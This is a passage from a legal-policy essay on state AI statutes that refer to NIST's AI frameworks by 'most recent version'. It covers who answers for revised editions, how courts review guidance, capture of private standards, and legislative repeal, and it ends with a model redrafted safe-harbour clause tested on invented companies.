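Before the White House ordered any deletions, conservatives had made a similar complaint about the original text. In an essay published a week after the 2024 election, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that a regulatory regime for AI was taking shape "without a single law passed by Congress". It said officials had filled the AI RMF with progressive priorities such as equity and sustainability. President Biden's order cited the framework half a dozen times, and the White House budget office told agencies to draw on it. Bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado then made it the standard for private companies, and Colorado's passed. A privacy group had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission that, among other things, OpenAI did not comply with the framework, although compliance was supposed to be voluntary.

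The essay overstates the case against Congress, which ordered the framework and put fairness, bias and ethics on its list of subjects. The complaint does hold for sustainability, which was not on that list. Colorado's legislators also voted for their own reference clause. But they did not vote for any edition that NIST might publish afterwards, and that part of the complaint applies whoever is in charge of NIST.

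The essay also warned about a draft bill by the Texas representative Giovanni Capriglione, a much-changed version of which became the Texas act. In 2024, a Texan who shared the essay's worries could have objected that the clause would import a Democratic administration's views on equity. Since July 2025, a Texan who likes those parts of the Profile can object that a Republican White House may delete them. A president elected in 2028 could then order them put back, and Texas legislators would have voted on neither the original passages nor the changes.

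NIST describes the 2023 process as open and driven by consensus, while the revision began with an instruction about which subjects to remove. Defenders of the instruction can reply that voters elected the president who gave it, but not the people who attended NIST's workshops. That is a fair defence of changing a federal document, but it doesn't justify any effect on the Texas statute, which the president has no power to amend.

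### Who answers for the new text

Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces how another voluntary NIST text, the Cybersecurity Framework of 2014, acquired legal force. Federal officials matched their yearly security audits to it in 2016, and a presidential order made agencies use it in 2017. Contractors then adopted it, and Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states later offered a legal defence to companies that followed it. Liu recommends the same path for AI because it avoids slow legislation. But no single person decided that the framework should be law, so it is hard to know whom to blame for a bad edition.

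Suppose NIST publishes a new edition of its Profile in 2027 that drops the advice on testing for bias, and a Texas company uses it to escape a penalty. A Texan who objects can write to a legislator, who will correctly answer that the act relies on national experts. NIST will answer, also correctly, that its guide is voluntary and that Texas chose to attach a penalty to it.

Texans can vote out their state legislators, who didn't write the new edition. They can also vote for a different president, but few people will base that vote on a risk management guide, and most of the country's voters live under other states' laws.

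**Legislative oversight.** Congress can question NIST's leaders, cut their budget or rewrite their instructions. The House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on the Action Plan in January. Its members have reason to ask whether the framework serves national policy, but much less reason to ask how it affects a defence in the Texas business code. The Texas legislature has reason to ask about that defence, but it has no authority over a federal agency. It can summon the state's own officials, but they didn't change the framework.

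**Notice and comment.** The duty to publish a draft and consider comments applies to binding federal rules, not to guidance. NIST often consults voluntarily. For example, its new guide to attacks on machine learning is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The 2020 act says that NIST should update the AI RMF in collaboration with public and private organisations, but this is much weaker than a duty to publish a draft and answer objections. Comments also can't do much once an instruction has settled which subjects must be removed.

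Some federal texts are not public. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Federal agencies already faced a lawsuit by then (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). If a state gave legal credit for passing those tests, its residents could not find out what a company had done to earn it.

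### Suing over guidance

A court can set aside a federal agency's action only if the action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A published edition of a NIST guide meets the first condition. The second is hard to meet, because the guide gets its legal effect from Texas rather than from NIST.

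Courts have mostly refused to review reports that influence other people's decisions without binding anyone. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer, and cities and employers cited its report when they restricted smoking. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a district judge ruled largely in their favour without a trial. The federal appeals court in Richmond threw the case out in 2002 because the report had no direct legal consequences. In 2011 a Justice Department report described fans of the rap group Insane Clown Posse as a loosely organised gang, and some fans sued, saying that local police harassed them because of it. An appeals court found in 2015 that they had standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring a case, but in 2017 it found that the report was not a final action they could challenge.

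Those reports had persuaded people, but no statute gave them force, whereas a reference clause gives an outside standard legal force. *Bennett* itself concerned a federal wildlife agency's opinion that was formally only advice to another agency, which ran reservoirs in the Klamath basin. The Supreme Court held that the opinion was final because an agency that followed its terms could lawfully harm protected fish, which is close to a safe harbour. In *Tozzi v. HHS* (2001), the appeals court in Washington heard a challenge to the government's decision to list dioxin as a known carcinogen. The report containing the list had no regulatory force of its own, but workplace safety rules attached warning duties to its latest edition. The court reached the merits and rejected the challenge on the science.

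A challenger to a new Profile could therefore argue that it is final, although the legal consequence in *Bennett* came from a federal statute and here it would come from Texas law. Finding a plaintiff looks harder. A company can use another framework, so it would struggle to show that it had lost the defence. A person harmed by an AI system can't sue under the Texas act and has no legal stake in who can use the defence against the attorney general.

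Texas would have the best reason to object but perhaps the weakest legal case. In *Pennsylvania v. New Jersey* (1976), Pennsylvania challenged New Jersey's tax on commuters, which reduced Pennsylvania's revenue because it gave its residents credit for taxes they paid to other states. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, reasoning that Pennsylvania had inflicted the loss on itself by granting the credit. A federal lawyer would argue that Texas did the same by writing "most recent version" into its law.

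### The attorney general's discretion

The Texas attorney general, who is elected, decides alone whether to sue, so he can soften the effect of an edition that is too strict. He could announce, for example, that he won't pursue a company that still follows the July 2024 Profile, much as OSHA overlooks breaches of old standards by employers who follow better new ones. A successor could drop the policy, and a company couldn't rely on it in court.

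The attorney general can do much less about an edition that requires too little. If a company meets the conditions of the defence, the statute protects it whatever he thinks of NIST's work. He could dispute whether the company "substantially" complied. He could also challenge the clause as an unlawful delegation, but he would then be attacking a statute he normally defends.

### When competitors capture a private standard

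Standards written by private bodies carry a different danger, because some of the people writing them sell products the standards affect. The best-documented case involves the National Electrical Code. In 1980 an expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association had backed a change to allow plastic tubing for electrical wiring in buildings, and it needed only the votes of members at the annual meeting. Makers of steel tubing, including Allied Tube, the country's largest, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a national sales director and employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The members rejected the change by 394 votes to 390.

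The association concluded that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. Indian Head, which made the plastic tubing, then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that it was only lobbying for a text that governments would adopt, and lobbying is generally immune from antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. It reasoned that the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition, no matter how often states adopted its code.

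The award covered only part of the harm. Indian Head recovered for sales it lost because builders and inspectors respected the code in its own right. It had not sought damages for the harm caused when states and cities wrote the code into law, so the case provides no remedy for the people living under the laws that those four votes changed.

A standard can also be misinterpreted between editions. In the 1970s, an official of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler code 46 states had adopted, helped produce a letter that wrongly implied a new safety device failed to meet the code. A colleague on his committee worked for the company that dominated the market for such devices, and its salesmen showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code's wording had not changed, so a legislature watching only for new editions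 would have missed the problem.

These cases give private bodies that write AI standards a reason to police their committees. If large developers packed a committee to exclude a small rival's method from ISO 42001, the rival might have a claim for triple damages. The antitrust laws don't apply to NIST, which is a federal agency. A private standards body may therefore have more to fear from a lawsuit than NIST does, though it may have less democratic legitimacy.

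### How often legislatures repeal a reference

The usual answer to these problems is that the legislature can delete the clause that refers to the outside standard. Legislatures have done so, and the cases show when it works. Colorado's repeal is a weak test because people there objected to duties the state itself had created, not to changes NIST had made.

Pennsylvania's building law adopted each new edition of the model codes unless an advisory council objected. The 2009 edition required fire sprinklers in new houses, and the requirement took effect on 1 January 2011. Home builders, who put the cost at thousands of dollars a house, campaigned against it, and in April the legislature repealed it for one- and two-family homes. Repeal worked as a safeguard within four months, but the legislature also reversed the default by requiring a two-thirds vote of the council for new provisions. The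 council turned down the whole 2012 edition and nearly all of the next one, and Pennsylvanians kept building to the 2009 codes until October 2018.

State taxes show both results. After Congress cut federal business taxes in July 2025, Delaware, which follows the federal code automatically, rejected some of the cuts in a special session that November. Its budget officials had expected the lost revenue. In 2001 Congress voted to phase out a federal credit for state estate taxes, and every state had a tax tied to that credit. Roughly a third of the states changed their laws to keep an estate tax. In most of the others, the tax had disappeared by 2005. Some of those legislatures no doubt welcomed its end, but many never had to vote on it.

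Legislatures acted when a change imposed a visible cost on an organised group or the state budget. A stricter Profile would meet that condition, since companies would tell legislators about it within weeks. A weaker one would cost companies nothing, and the people it left less protected would probably never have heard of the Profile. Repeal therefore works well against an outside standard that becomes too demanding but poorly against one that becomes too lax.

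## Drafting the clause and testing it

Suppose a state passes a law against AI systems that discriminate unlawfully, and the drafter adds a one-line defence, simpler than the Texas one:

> A company is not liable under this act if it complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, sell software that screens job applicants, and both built their safeguards around the July 2024 Profile. On 1 March 2028 NIST publishes a new edition that adds some precautions and drops others, so a company that meets one edition may not meet the other. Birch adopts the new edition on 10 March, while Alder plans to do so in the autumn. On 15 March both companies' software unlawfully rejects a group of older applicants, and the state sues in June.

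### Three wordings on the same dates

The one-line clause doesn't specify the date on which a company must comply. If the court judges compliance as of 15 March, Birch has a defence and Alder, two weeks behind, has none. If it judges compliance as of June, Alder could adopt the new edition in April and escape liability for an incident that happened while it followed the old one. Courts usually judge conduct by the rules in force at the time, so March is the more likely date, but adding "on the date of the incident" would have settled it.

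If the clause named the July 2024 edition, Alder would have the defence, but Birch would lose it for following newer advice unless it had also kept up the old precautions. A one-year conforming period like Ohio's would protect both companies, because the new edition would count immediately and the old one would count until 1 March 2029.

Suppose that NIST withdraws the Profile on 1 March and publishes nothing in its place. A clause that names the 2024 edition still works, since the text exists. Under the latest-version wording, the companies would argue that the 2024 edition is still the most recent one. The state would reply that a withdrawn guide has no current version. The companies have the better argument, but they would have to go to court to win it. A conforming period doesn't help, because it starts only when a revision appears.

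Finally, suppose the new edition's only change is to delete everything on bias. This is plausible, since the White House has already told NIST to remove certain subjects from the related AI RMF. On 12 March Birch releases an update without testing it for bias, because the latest advice no longer calls for that. Under the latest-version wording, Birch has a defence in a discrimination case about software it never tested for discrimination. A conforming period doesn't change this, because the new edition counts immediately. Only the fixed reference denies Birch the defence, although the same wording treated Birch unfairly when the revision was ordinary.

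### Deciding how a new edition gets in

Arnold and Bernardo give three reasons for resistance to updating. Companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law to things they never meant to cover, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to do the job. They propose reviews at predictable intervals, set procedures with notice and public input, a competent body with enough resources to make the updates, and limits on how far an update may go. They were writing about compute thresholds, but these remedies also suit a reference to a framework.

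A drafter can start with a dated version and a duty to review it. In this wording and the rest, "the department" is the state's technology department:

> "Profile" means the edition dated 26 July 2024. By 1 December each year the department shall report to the legislature on whether to name a later edition.

This keeps unread text out of the law and makes somebody look at the subject every year, but the legislature can ignore the report. SB 53 uses this device for its definitions. The State of California's public web page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists each year's due date beside a space for the filing date, so anyone can spot a missing report. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators replaced that power with the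 yearly report. Arnold and Bernardo had warned a few months earlier that provisions for updating a law tend to drop out of bills unless somebody champions them.

The Ohio Revised Code (2025) requires an agency to assign many of its rules a review date no more than five years away. If the agency picks a later date, the five-year date applies anyway. Five years is too long for AI, but a drafter could copy this default with a shorter period.

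A drafter who wants faster updates can adopt each revision automatically unless an official objects in time:

> A later edition replaces the current one 180 days after it is published, unless the department finds within the first 90 days that the later edition weakens protection against the harms this act covers.

Congress uses this device for toys, with the same 90 and 180 days, and has used it for other products. For toys, the U.S. Code also lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopt only a section of a revision. For garage-door openers, it gave the Commission just 30 days to object, and the test was whether the revision carried out the purposes of the law, not whether it improved safety. The notices come often enough to need regular staff. NCLA's *Petitioners Appendix Vol. 2* (2020), filed by a legal group that challenged a rule on infant bath seats, lists the Commission's original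 rule from June 2010 and revisions from July 2012 and December 2013.

Automatic adoption keeps the law current when officials are slow to act. But it also treats silence as consent, so a busy department can adopt an edition that nobody there has read. The drafter also has to decide when the clock starts. In the toy safety law, it starts when ASTM notifies the Commission, which ASTM has good reason to do because it wants the government to adopt its revision. A state can't order NIST to notify it, so the model wording starts the clock on the day the edition is published.

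The legislature can also be the objector. The Ohio Revised Code's *Review and revision process* (2023) gives legislators 65 days to invalidate a rule an agency proposes. A similar power over new editions of a standard would have little effect in Texas, whose legislature is seldom in session.

Approval reverses the effect of silence:

> A later edition counts only from the date on which the department approves it by rule.

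If the law requires the department to approve each new edition, the old edition stays in force when the department does nothing. That is the safer default for a legal defence, where the main risk is a lax new edition that nobody complains about. Approval also works best in states whose courts bar legislatures from adopting future versions. SB 53 uses approval for federal incident-reporting rules.

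California's *SB 1047* would have required a separate state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to approve the agency's yearly regulations. A second body can catch a careless change, but it can also stall the update.

The main drawback of approval is the time it takes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a federal agency normally takes public comments and then waits 30 to 60 days before a rule takes effect. White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. A department also needs people who can judge the new text. If the legislature assigns this work without funding it, the reference will in practice stay fixed.

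### Moving companies from one edition to the next

A conforming period protects companies that need time to change:

> A company that complied with the old edition when a new one took effect counts as complying with this section for one year.

The Texas legislature included a grace period for updated standards in another law it passed in the same 2025 session as the AI act, though the AI act itself has none. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they had a recognised security programme at the time. When a publisher updates a standard, the business has until the standard's own implementation date or the first anniversary of its publication, whichever is later, to comply with the update.

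The cybersecurity law still has flaws that a drafter shouldn't copy. A programme continues to qualify "if the entity updates the program" by the deadline, so after a breach in the third month, nobody can be sure whether the business had protection until it updates or misses the date. The model clause avoids this problem by saying "counts as complying". Like Ohio's law, the cybersecurity law also uses the old title of NIST's cybersecurity framework, although it accepts "other similar frameworks" as well.

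People harmed during a conforming period bear the loss, because the company only had to take the older precautions. If a new edition corrects a dangerous mistake, a year is too long, so the department should be able to shorten the period in an emergency.

A choice between editions protects the companies that move early:

> During that year a company may comply with either edition.

When the US Justice Department replaced its 1991 design standards for disability access, it let builders of new commercial premises follow either the 1991 or the 2010 standards for 18 months, until March 2012. Without such a choice, a company can lose its protection by switching to the new standard before the deadline.

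Companies will choose whichever edition is easier. A company halfway through the change may also meet neither edition. If Alder had replaced half of its old safeguards by 15 March, the words "either edition" would not help it. A drafter could accept a mixture, but companies could then combine the least demanding parts of both. It is simpler to tell companies to finish the new safeguards before they remove the old ones.

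### Setting limits and planning for the end

A minimum content puts some requirements beyond the publisher's reach:

> Whichever edition it follows, the company must have tested the version of its system in use for unlawful discrimination and kept the results.

Congress set a minimum of this kind for drywall because sulfur in some boards corrodes metal in homes. The law lets a private ASTM standard set the sulfur limit, but only at a level not associated with elevated rates of corrosion. ASTM is free to revise the standard, but if the Commission finds within 90 days that a new limit doesn't meet this requirement, it must "continue to enforce the prior version".

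AI has few measures as simple as sulfur content, so a legislature would have to list subjects or tests instead. It can choose them from the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, which include safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. The statute would then list only the few that the act depends on. The purpose clause that Arnold and Bernardo recommend for thresholds sets a similar limit. But legislators must write this list themselves and keep it current, which is the work they hoped to avoid by referring to NIST.

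A named fallback deals with a text that disappears:

> If the publisher withdraws the Profile without replacing it, the last approved edition still counts. An edition with a new title or number is still the Profile.

SB 1047 had a fallback for a missing regulation, and the toy law covers a change of publisher by extending to ASTM's "successor entity". Neither covers a publisher that withdraws its text, so a drafter has to add a provision for that. The drawback of a fallback is that companies may keep following a document that nobody corrects any more.

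An expiry date limits that cost:

> A withdrawn edition stops counting two years after its withdrawal.

Ohio's emergency rules take effect without the usual procedure. According to the Register of Ohio's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, such a rule expires on the 121st day unless the agency has readopted it in the normal way. An expiry date forces a decision about renewal, but somebody loses if no decision is made. Expiry suits a defence better than a duty, because companies that lose a defence will ask the legislature for a new one, while the public may not notice that it has lost the protection of a duty. A two-year expiry period allows time for a regular legislative session even in Texas.

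Public posting tells everyone which text applies:

> The department shall post every approved edition with the dates on which it takes effect and expires. A company may rely on the posted information.

The drywall law requires the Commission to publish in the Federal Register its decision that a private standard qualifies, and the new Illinois law requires an agency to post equivalent federal texts. Posting a NIST guide costs almost nothing, but a state would need permission to post a private standard that is on sale. Under the sentence on reliance, a mistake by the state, such as a wrong date on the page, could excuse a company that should have lost its case.

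### The redrafted clause

No clause needs all nine devices, and some of them are alternatives. The redraft below uses approval instead of automatic adoption, because the reference is part of a defence:

> (a) A company is not liable under this act for an incident if, on the date of the incident, it substantially complied with subsection (c) and with an approved edition of the Generative AI Profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
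>
> (b) The edition dated 26 July 2024 is an approved edition. Within 120 days after a later edition appears, under any title or number, the department shall take public comments and decide by rule whether to approve it. The department shall approve it unless it weakens protection against the harms this act covers. Approval applies from the day the edition appeared, and the previous edition remains approved for one year after the decision.
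>
> (c) Whichever edition it follows, the company must have tested for unlawful discrimination in the version of its system in use and kept the results.
>
> (d) If the publisher withdraws the Profile without replacing it, the last approved edition remains approved for two years.
>
> (e) The department shall post every approved edition with the dates on which its approval starts and ends. A company may rely on that page.
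>
> (f) By 1 December each year the department shall report to the legislature on whether the approved editions and subsection (c) still serve the purposes of this act.

In the ordinary revision, Alder has the defence because the 2024 edition still counts on 15 March. Birch has it too if the department approves the new edition, since approval applies retroactively from 1 March. The department's deadline is 29 June, so a court hearing a case filed earlier that month might have to wait. Until the department decides, Birch risks having no defence unless it keeps the old safeguards. The department faces no penalty for missing the deadline. If it never decides, the clause works like a fixed reference to the 2024 edition with a minimum attached, which is a tolerable outcome.

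After a withdrawal, both companies keep the defence until 1 March 2030, when it lapses unless the legislature has named another text.

If the new edition deletes the advice on bias, Alder keeps the defence and Birch loses it. The department should refuse that edition, because the law is about discrimination and the edition weakens protection against it. If the department approved it anyway, perhaps under political pressure, Birch would still fail subsection (c), because it released its update without testing it. But that minimum covers only discrimination, so if NIST deleted its advice on security instead, only the department could block the weaker edition.

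| Wording | Ordinary revision | Withdrawal | Advice on bias deleted | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Birch only, if the court looks at 15 March | Probably both, after a dispute | Both | A company can lose the defence overnight, or keep it without testing for the harm |
| July 2024 edition | Alder; Birch only if it kept the old safeguards | Both, indefinitely | Alder only | The text ages, and early movers lose out |
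| Latest version with a one-year conforming period | Both | Probably both, after a dispute | Both | A weaker edition counts at once |
| Redrafted clause | Alder; Birch once the department approves | Both, until 1 March 2030 | Alder only | The state needs expert staff, early movers wait for an answer, and the minimum covers one subject |

A state with no technical staff might do better with only the fixed reference and subsection (c). The clause would then become outdated, and a later legislature would need to name a new edition.

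### Questions for judging an existing clause

1. Can the publisher change what the law requires, or what it excuses, without any decision by the state?
2. Which edition applies, and on what date does a court check whether the company complied?
3. On the day a new edition appears, what happens to a company that has already switched and to one that hasn't?
4. Who can refuse a new edition, and which edition applies if that person does nothing?
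5. If the publisher deleted the part that matters most to this law, what would a company still have to do?
6. What happens if the publisher withdraws, renames or splits the text?
7. Can a person with no lawyer find out which edition is in force, and read it for free?
8. If the next edition were too lax, who would notice, and what could they do about it?
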